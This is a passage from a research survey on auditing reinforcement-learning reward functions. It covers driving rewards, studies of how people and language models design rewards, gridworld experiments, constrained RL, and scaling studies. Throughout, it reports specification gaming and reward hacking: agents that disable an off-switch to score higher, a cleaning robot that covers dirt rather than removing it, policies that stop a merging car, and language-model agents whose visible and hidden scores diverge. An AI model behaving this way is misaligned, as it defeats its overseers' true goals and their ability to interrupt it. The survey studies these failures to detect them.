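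The argument is sound for the purposes of the audit because it separates what the reward should measure from what helps a beginner learn. Knox and colleagues did not test whether the method works in practice. They list learning from a reward that passes their checks on shaping, preference order and risk tolerance as future work.

### The 2024 review

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found many of the same weaknesses. A flat collision penalty treats a slow bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian alike. Some progress terms reward distance or speed even when the car is driving away from its destination. Many papers left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. The review covers at least five of the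 ten focus papers, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

The review also criticises the common practice of adding the terms together without weights, saying this gives safety and progress equal weight. That is true only if the terms are of similar size. The pedestrian reward is an unweighted sum, but a collision at any speed subtracts at least 500 points, while a step of delay subtracts 0.1. Its priorities depend on how large each term is and how often it applies. The review suggests using rulebooks instead, which rank rules by importance rather than weighting them.

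Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions other than the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which they considered hard to apply. They judged it impractical to verify by hand that a reward never encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. This is a fair criticism of the search for loopholes, since nobody can list every trajectory. It applies less to the crash-or-parked test, which took Knox and colleagues a few lines of arithmetic per paper once they had the missing details.

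The review proposes building an automatic framework on top of programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios. These programs test the trained car, which may crash because of poor training even if its reward is sound. To test the reward, an auditor would also have to calculate the reward that a safer response would have earned in the same scenario.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of reward auditing with UPPAAL, the model checker that Mallozzi and colleagues used for their racing car. One check confirms that the comfort reward falls when acceleration or turning speed exceeds 80 per cent of the maximum. Engineers must first write the reward as an automaton, which the papers in the 2023 audit did not do.

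### Work since 2025

Searches of preprints on driving, medicine, robotics and power grids found no comparable audit since 2025, though one may have been published elsewhere. The closest papers catalogue rewards, compare them by training systems on them, or propose better ways to design them.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts reward terms by purpose and by how often they apply. It lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving systems trained on three different rewards and finds that the choice of reward changes how much attention they give to the planned route. This finding is about what the systems learned and does not establish whether any of the rewards ranks a crash above staying parked. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*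 (2026) offers a procedure for avoiding redundant terms, reward hacking and conflicts with people's preferences when writing a new reward.

Medical researchers have come closer to treating the reward itself as something to test. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that a main part of any study be testing how sensitive the results are to the reward's definition. It argues that if small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, researchers have found a problem with the specification and cannot claim to have found the best treatment. It also warns against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because optimisation can produce a policy that violates them when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

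*medR* (2026) uses hand-written clinical rewards as baselines for an automated design method. One gives +100 if the patient survives to discharge and −100 if the patient dies. Without discounting, this reward ranks treatments purely by survival rate, so it cannot favour a treatment that kills more patients, but it ignores lasting disability. *medR* replaced another published reward, based on days without a ventilator, because it gave too little guidance for the patients in its study.

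*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tabulates published reward formulas for power grids, which makes an audit easy to start. One formula subtracts 200 if the simulation ends in failure. Otherwise it adds a reward for spare capacity and subtracts 50 times the fraction by which each line exceeds its limit. A single line at 140 per cent of its limit therefore subtracts 20 points a step, and after ten steps the overload penalty equals the penalty for failure. Whether failure could ever score higher than continued operation depends on the spare-capacity term and on how long a line can stay overloaded in the simulator.

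## Studies of how people and language models design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error, a subject on which Knox and colleagues had previously known of no research. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. The team then tested whether a reward that works with one learning algorithm can fail with another, and whether experts can write a correct reward for a very small task.

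### The Hungry-Thirsty task

The task takes place on a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some squares. An agent can move, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and then stays thirsty until it drinks. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

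A designer writes only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1] for the states hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of these four numbers and ranked the versions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau between the rankings at learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 was 0.11. Ignoring ties, this means that a pair of rewards had the same order in both rankings only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Changing the discount factor gave tau values between 0.04 and 0.12. Those results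 are harder to interpret because changing the discount factor, unlike changing the learning rate, also changes how a reward ranks trajectories.

A second experiment compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that practitioners had written. The rank correlation (tau) was within 0.1 of zero for four of the six pairs of algorithms, and the highest was 0.25, between PPO and A2C. The plain true reward was the best one for both PPO and A2C.

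The gap between algorithms was largest for the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Agents trained with DDQN went without hunger for an average of 46 steps per episode, and agents trained with A2C for almost none. In 30 new runs of each, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap shrank, as expected when retesting the largest of many gaps, but remained statistically significant. Random variation probably also lowers the correlations, since each score averages only ten runs.

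### What 30 practitioners wrote

In the main study, 30 people from four American universities had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Participants qualified as experts if they had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. They could train agents during the hour, and tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward, 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards.

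The team computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so poor training could not explain a failure. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], worked in the first layout and failed in the second. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink, the average delay, and the food is either three or nine steps from the water. The agent can make a round trip to the food, turning back when it gets thirsty, or stay at the water and keep drinking.

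| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out, hungry, at 0.5 each | 3 | 9 |
| Steps eating, at 1.0 each | 7 | 1 |
| Steps back, hungry and thirsty, at −0.05 each | 3 | 9 |
| Total for the trip | 8.35 | 5.05 |
| Total for staying at the water as long | 6.5 | 9.5 |

With the food nine steps away, the agent earns nearly twice as much reward by never eating. None of the four numbers looks wrong, because the worst state has the lowest value and the best state has the highest. The fault comes from how long the agent spends in each state, which depends on the map. The participant who wrote this reward described this danger aloud during the session.

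Booth and colleagues report that 83 per cent of participants chose rewards one state at a time, by asking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over an episode. They consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Participants may also have missed some faults because the software placed the food and water at random each time someone trained an agent. A designer who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners.

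The study's evidence of overfitting is weaker. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" amounts to four extra steps without hunger in a 200-step episode. The test also doesn't account for which algorithm the participant chose, so someone who just picked a worse reward counts as having overfitted. Some differences were still very large. One participant replaced a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode under DDQN with one that gave about 0.2.

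Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. The first stays stable for an auditor to examine while the designers keep tuning the second.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

The team could identify invalid rewards because they knew the true one. An auditor who lacks a true reward can instead ask someone who knows the task to rank some trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is a version of Kendall's tau:

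$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs of trajectories that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. If 60 agree, 6 disagree and none tie, the coefficient is 54/66, or about 0.82. If those six pairs had equal returns under the reward instead of being reversed, the coefficient would be about 0.95.

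In tasks that never end, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair, because the starting potentials do not cancel.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, however much is at stake. In the paper's driving example, a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 and ranks above a parked one, although most people would prefer it to stay parked. The other five pairs match people's preferences, so the coefficient is 0.67. With 66 pairs, one such reversal would leave the coefficient at 0.97. An auditor should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

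Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient on the Hungry-Thirsty task. For each choice, they saw two rewards and video clips of 12 ranked trajectories, and chose the reward that better fitted the ranking. Each participant made four choices in each of three conditions. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without the coefficient to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with both. Participants also chose faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

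The 65 per cent figure is the most direct evidence so far on whether people can tell what a readable reward will produce. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward produced agents that went without hunger for fewer than two steps per episode on average, while the other produced at least 29. In each of those 11 pairs, the failing reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and the working one did not. Anyone who knew to check that number could have chosen correctly every time by reading the rewards. Three participants made no mistakes without the coefficient, but one of them still said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

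The results with the coefficient probably overstate its value in practice, because the researchers ranked the trajectories by the true reward instead of asking an expert to rank them. They used the same reward to decide which choices were correct. A real expert may be inconsistent or overlook something.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags, and chose the better landing in each pair. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of the pairs and tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match the researcher's choices. All eleven could see the return that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

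Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent for the group without it. The second group had only five people, and its average and reported standard error are possible only if one person's reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the second group's average would have doubled if one more person's reward had succeeded as often. Reported workload was 30 per cent lower with the coefficient. The work was still slow, as participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

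Muslimani and colleagues then had a computer fit the eight weights to a smoothed version of the coefficient, using all 148 choices. Agents trained on the fitted weights landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, about as often as those trained on rewards that people had tuned with the coefficient.

### One environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had earlier tested a possible remedy for rewards that work in one layout and fail in another. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines them. The program treats each reward as evidence about the true one. If the designer wrote weights $\tilde\theta$ for environment $M$, and $\xi$ is the best trajectory under those weights, the method assumes that

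$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,R(\xi;\theta)\big)$$

where $R(\xi;\theta)$ is the return of that trajectory if the true weights are $\theta$, and $\beta$ reflects how reliable the designer is. A designer is thus more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment at hand. For example, a reward written for a room with a vase but no people reveals how much the designer cares about the vase and nothing about people. The program combines the evidence from all the environments and plans with the average of the resulting distribution over weights.

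Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five small grids, first one grid at a time and then all five together. Across this study and another with a robot arm, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4 per cent less time on average than designing for all of them together, and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two methods performed about equally well when every environment contained all of them.

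Participants in the grid study copied a route that the researchers showed them, so the study did not test whether they could decide what they wanted. The method also changes what an auditor has to examine, because nobody wrote the final weights, and they are reliable only if each separate reward produced good behaviour in its own environment.

### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have also used language models to automate the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems that do this on a benchmark called BIRD. In most of them, a language model reads descriptions of the task and environment and proposes several reward programs. The system trains a policy on each program and evaluates the results. The model then uses this feedback to revise the best program,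 and the cycle repeats.

The researchers compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve scored highest on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as including the environment's source code in the prompt. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback and keeping the version of each policy that scored highest during training. The researchers combined several simple choices into two new methods, which had the highest scores overall.

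These scores depend on the benchmarks' own measures. The model writes rewards without access to the reference reward, but on three of the four groups of tasks, most methods use that reference to choose which candidate to keep. A fault in the reference reward can therefore affect the choice, even if the fault does not appear in the model's code.

### High scores and unnatural behaviour

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot had completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural its behaviour looked. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on Assistax, which simulates robots caring for patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, which tests a humanoid robot's walking and crawling.

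Of 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. This evidence is limited because there were only two raters and they knew the purpose of the study. They also gave the lowest possible naturalness rating in 70 of 73 judgements on HumanoidBench, so the ratings do not show that a higher reward made the behaviour less natural.

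Policies that the researchers wrote by hand provide stronger evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and another rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. These policies were not trained, so if the true objective is to walk or crawl as a person would, the reference reward must be at fault. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort, but the paper describes no term for which way the robot faces or how it moves its legs. Hopping backwards would be acceptable if the designers wanted only an upright body moving at the right speed.

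In another case, a policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. That is enough to cause severe pain, so the fault does not depend on the raters' taste. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so an auditor checking only for missing attributes could have marked force as covered. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

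### Auditing machine-written rewards

Rewards that language models write have some advantages for an auditor. They are usually short Python functions that add up named parts, such as a reward for reaching a button and another for pressing it. Many systems record how each part changes during training, and some also have the model explain what the code is meant to do, so the auditor can check the code against the explanation.

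BIRD's results suggest that simple checks of this code reveal little about the resulting behaviour, though the paper did not test whether people could predict behaviour from the code. In one round on a button-pressing task, all eight candidate rewards passed the checks for coding errors, but the policies they produced ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded 89 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a screening step before training rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

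Comparing the code with the reference reward did not help either. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the two for four methods. The machine-written rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones were (about 0.2 to 0.3 against 0.65 on the robot arm tasks). But the correlation between distance and benchmark score was close to zero, and further rounds of revision mostly failed to reduce the distance. A large distance from the reference reward is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and the reference may itself be faulty.

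The effect of a reward function's weights is hard to predict from the code, whether a person or a language model wrote it. BIRD suggests that later revisions mainly adjust weights, and in the Hungry-Thirsty studies, changing one of four readable numbers could determine whether the agent ever ate. A language model may avoid the participants' habit of judging one state at a time, but BIRD did not test this and used only one model to write the rewards.

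An auditor must also examine whatever the system used to choose among the candidates. Some methods replace the benchmark score with a language model that judges frames from a video. In one study, this judge was about as accurate as human raters on poor policies, but its average error nearly doubled on the best ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and some camera angles hid the outcome the judge was meant to assess. The judge scored the obscured clips anyway, and the problem was discovered only when people watched them.

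## Experiments in small and constrained environments

Nobody had a formula for natural walking, so the BIRD researchers had to watch video clips to find faults in their reference rewards. In a small artificial world, experimenters write the true reward themselves and can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of such worlds at DeepMind, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each is a board of at most 10 by 10 cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The small size makes learning easy and leaves few other factors that could confuse the result. Leike and colleagues regard the worlds as minimal checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a real safety-critical setting. Safe behavior in these worlds is much weaker evidence of how an algorithm will behave in a real setting.

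### Visible reward and hidden performance

Every world has a visible reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden performance function, which is the true reward. In several worlds the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch world, the direct route to the goal passes through a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent there until the episode ends. A longer route passes over a button that disables the freeze. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour takes 12, the direct route earns 43 half the time and −100 otherwise, an average of −28.5, while the detour earns 38. The hidden function counts only episodes without an interruption, so it gives 43 to the direct route and 38 to the detour. Disabling the off switch therefore scores 66.5 points higher than the direct route under the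 visible reward, but 5 points lower under the hidden function.

In another environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a shorter route by pushing the box into a position it can't be moved back from, or a longer route that keeps the box movable. The visible reward counts only the steps and the goal. The hidden function also subtracts 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner.

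DeepMind (2017) found that A2C and Rainbow, two leading algorithms of the time, both took irreversible actions in the box world. In the off-switch world, A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow went straight to the goal. Rainbow behaved safely only because it failed to maximise the visible reward, so anyone who judged the reward by Rainbow's behaviour would have missed its fault.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a similar accident with language models that received each board as text, with no description of the goal. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden score and −1.6 on the visible one, because it mistook the freezing cell for an object to collect and walked into it. In the game where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one. When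 Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

The true reward in these worlds is exact, but researchers choose its formula. One world contains an item worth 5 points that makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random. Çağatan and Zhao treat the visible reward as the true one, whereas *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts the 5 points, so the same run can have two different true scores.

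### A robot that covers dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a world in which a robot can get a good reading from a simple sensor without cleaning anything. Four cells of a 5-by-5 grid hold dirt and one holds a bin. The robot can vacuum dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that are empty or covered, so covered dirt counts as clean. The true reward is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin.

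Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt scored 24 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward. The policy that always delivered dirt averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward, so the proxy barely distinguished the two policies.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network on a single layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps. The training reward at each step was the change in the proxy plus a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. A second agent trained for 800 episodes with the same reward, minus a penalty of 2 for each act of covering and 2 for still carrying dirt at the end of the episode.

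| | Proxy only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Reported rise in the proxy | 2 | 3 |
| Reported total cost | 2 | 1 |

A robot that does nothing gets a proxy reward of 20 out of 24, because 20 cells are clean at the start, so a reward of 23 is only 3 points better than doing nothing.

### The accounting identity

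Osei proves that every episode in this world satisfies

$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}$$

where the proxy total is the rise in the proxy from start to finish. Suppose the robot delivers $d$ units of dirt, covers $c$ and is still carrying $a$ at the end, where $a$ is 0 or 1. Vacuuming or covering a unit raises the proxy by 1, so the proxy total is $d+c+a$. The true total is $d$ and the cost total is $c+a$, which together make the same sum. Dirt that the robot never touches adds nothing to any of the totals.

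The proof depends on each unit having only one outcome. If the robot could cover a unit and later vacuum it up and deliver it, the proxy would rise by 1, but the sum of the true and cost totals would rise by 2.

With a hard limit of $K$ on the cost, the true total in every episode would be at least the proxy total minus $K$. Osei did not test such a limit, and a robot that does nothing would satisfy it with a proxy total, cost and true total of zero.

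Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward, but the identity also shows that anyone who could write this cost could have written the true reward instead. Leaving aside discounting and the bonus, the proxy total minus twice the cost total equals the true total minus the cost total, so the true total is the proxy total minus the cost total.

The reported numbers are inconsistent. With 20 clean cells at the start, the second agent's rise of 3 gives its final score of 23, but the first agent's rise of 2 gives 22, not the reported 23. The first agent may have covered two units and been carrying a third when the episode ended. If so, its proxy total and its cost total should both be 3. The identity would still hold, but two of the totals in Osei's check of it would be wrong.

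The second agent covered nothing and still had a cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. Osei nevertheless describes its policy as free of abandonment. Discounting may partly explain this behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, dirt picked up at step 10 earns 1 point immediately, while the penalty of 2 at step 40 is worth only about 0.43 at step 10. Picking up dirt and never delivering it therefore scores higher than leaving it on the floor. The robot's inputs also don't include a clock, so it cannot tell when the penalty is due.

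The experiment is weak evidence that the cost caused the improvement. Osei reports one final run for each agent, on the layout that both trained on. Half of the second agent's training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards the first agent's. Osei does not report a run with the demonstrations but without the cost, which would separate the two effects.

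Osei also wrote the cost with both exploits in mind. A designer who had thought only of covering would have left the robot free to raise the proxy by picking up one unit and keeping it.

### Cost functions that fail

Researchers test constrained algorithms mostly on larger benchmarks. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium, both keep the cost separate from the reward.

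In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained robots in Safety Gym with two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and set the cost limit to zero. The robots kept violating the constraint even after training had settled. He and colleagues observe that the algorithms oscillate around the limit, and when the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the average cost can only miss the limit by exceeding it. The cost is also zero until the robot is already in danger, so the robot gets no warning as it approaches danger.

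A negative limit of −1 stopped the violations under CPO but greatly reduced the reward, and it made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. He and colleagues then tried costs based on $d_t$, the distance to the nearest hazard at step $t$:

| Cost at each step | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(d_{t-1}-d_t,\,0)$ | Charges for any approach, even from far away | CPO had no violations but a poor reward, and PPO-Lagrangian had almost none and a good reward |
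| $d_{t-1}-d_t$ | Refunds the charge when the robot moves away | Both algorithms kept violating the constraint |
| 1 if $d_{t-1}-d_t \ge 0$, otherwise 0 | Also charges for standing still | Both had few or no violations but a very low reward |

He and colleagues attribute the failure of the refundable cost to its negative values. As with the sidewalk penalty in the CARLA reward, the positive and negative values cancel when there is no discounting, so a robot can drive straight through a hazard with a total cost of zero or less, provided it finishes at least as far from the nearest hazard as it began. He and colleagues describe the last cost in the table as a penalty for getting closer, but because the formula uses "$\ge$", it also penalizes a stationary robot.

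AutoCost searches for an extra cost automatically. It trains robots with costs computed by 50 small neural networks, keeps the networks that lead to the fewest violations, alters them at random and repeats the process. The chosen network adds a cost when the robot is close to a hazard. Both algorithms reached zero violations with this network in the environment used for the search and in three others, though they earned less reward. CPO failed to learn the task with a four-legged robot.

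A hand-written safety margin three times as wide also eliminated violations but reduced reward more. An auditor would have to check only one number for the margin, compared with 41 for the network, none of which were chosen by hand.

Later work has still found violations when the limit is set to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, compared 11 algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, though not with the AutoCost network. On one navigation task, the share of runs without a violation ranged from 15 to 88 per cent across the algorithms, and the safest algorithm earned a negative reward. Their own algorithm earned a positive reward and had no violations in 68 per cent of runs. On two tasks with a speed limit, at least 98 per cent of its runs had no violations.

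Wagner and colleagues explain why a cost limit of zero causes problems for methods that adjust the penalty $\lambda$ during training. These methods lower $\lambda$ only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost can't be negative, so $\lambda$ can never decrease. The robot stays overcautious if $\lambda$ starts too high and may remain unsafe if it starts too low.

### What an average limit allows

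Most research sets a positive limit on the average cost, and 25 is a common choice in Safety Gymnasium. Three invented policies show what such a limit accepts:

| 100 runs of each policy | Average cost | Runs without cost | Worst run | Meets a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 runs at 0 and 5 at 500 | 25 | 95 | 500 | Yes |
| All runs at 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | Yes |
| All runs at 26 | 26 | 0 | 26 | No |

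Limiting the average cost makes sense if the cost measures tyre wear. But if a cost of 500 means that the robot pinned someone against a wall, a policy can do this in five runs out of a hundred and stay within the limit, while a policy that never comes close to doing it can exceed the limit.

Published averages can hide the same pattern. In tests by Wagner and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the Car Circle task was 22, which would meet a limit of 25. But 86 per cent of its runs had no cost, so the other 14 per cent must have averaged about 157. Some of this spread may come from differences between the five times they trained the agent, since the results varied widely.

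A limit on the cost of each run would reject the policy with five disasters. A limit of zero on the average cost would also reject it, because costs that are never negative average zero only if every run has zero cost. This does not hold for the refundable cost, since a run with a negative total can cancel one with a positive total. Whichever limit the designers choose, an auditor needs the cost of every run as well as the average.

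### Constraints or penalties

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most reward functions combine a main task with things the agent must not do, and that the main task is often easy to specify. Keeping the prohibitions separate lets engineers reuse them across tasks, just as one speed limit applies to every vehicle on a road, wherever it is going. It also lets people judge a safety requirement in its own units. For example, a clinician can say how many low glucose readings a day are acceptable, whereas the right penalty in the insulin example depended on which policies the auditor compared.

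Anwar and colleagues learned constraints from one simulated robot's demonstrations and applied them to two other robots. With these constraints, both robots performed as well as an expert and committed no violations. Constraints from two comparison methods also produced no violations, but they forbade so much that the robots did worse than robots trained without constraints. Zero violations can therefore be a sign that a constraint is too strict.

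One argument against constraints is that a policy has no reason to stay below the limit if a violation brings more reward, whereas a penalty discourages every further violation. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward.

A more basic objection to safety constraints, which Singha (2026) raises in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, is that an agent can satisfy all of them and still exploit a faulty reward. Anwar and colleagues built a small track, similar to the boat race, on which an agent steps back and forth over one tile to collect points. Their method stopped this by learning a constraint from an expert that drove around the track as intended. Like the cleaning robot, the method needed examples of the right behaviour.

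Designers might try to avoid listing every prohibition by writing one general penalty for side effects. A common proposal penalizes the agent for any difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues warn that this fails when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. A robot that puts out a house fire would be penalized because the house would otherwise have burnt down, and it could reduce the penalty by relighting the fire.

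## Experiments that vary scale and data

An algorithm that fails to maximise a faulty reward can look safe, as Rainbow did in the off-switch world, even if a more capable system trained on the same reward would not. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training systems of varying capability on the same faulty rewards, which few earlier studies of reward hacking had done.

### Four environments and nine proxies

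All four environments are simulations. In the traffic environment, the trained policy controls the acceleration of a few cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic environment, the policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep social distancing rules in a city based on Austin, Texas, and it observes test results but not the true number of infections. The third environment is the glucose simulator that Fox and colleagues used, and the fourth is *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

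The team wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments, with three types of error. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something other than what the designers care about, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers too small an area or period, for example by measuring speed only near a merge.

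| Task | Fault in the proxy | Error | True reward fell | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
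| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Medical risk replaces treatment cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The team varied model size by changing the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger models usually earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the fall was a phase transition, with a sudden change in behaviour. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases and wrong concepts in three of four, but nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are safer.

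### The merging car

On one of the simulated roads, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, and one of the proxies favours a high average speed. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which outnumbered those on the ramp, then no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

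Suppose nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 1,200 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all ten average 24 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine average 30 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. Stopping the ramp car therefore raises the average speed from 24 to 27 metres per second, but if that car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average commute also rises, from 50 seconds to 96. One stopped car can reduce the average speed by a tenth at most, but it can add any amount to the average commute.

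The proxy always ranked stopping above merging, and model size affected only whether training found the stopping policy. An auditor could have found the fault with this arithmetic before any training, but only if they had thought to compare those two drives. Testing the small models would not have revealed it.

In two of the other cases, whether the larger model did harm depends on what the true reward includes. In the epidemic simulation, larger models tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political cost of imposing rules before the public could see signs of an outbreak. In the glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. With cheaper insulin, the same change in treatment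 could have counted as an improvement.

### Training time, actions and observations

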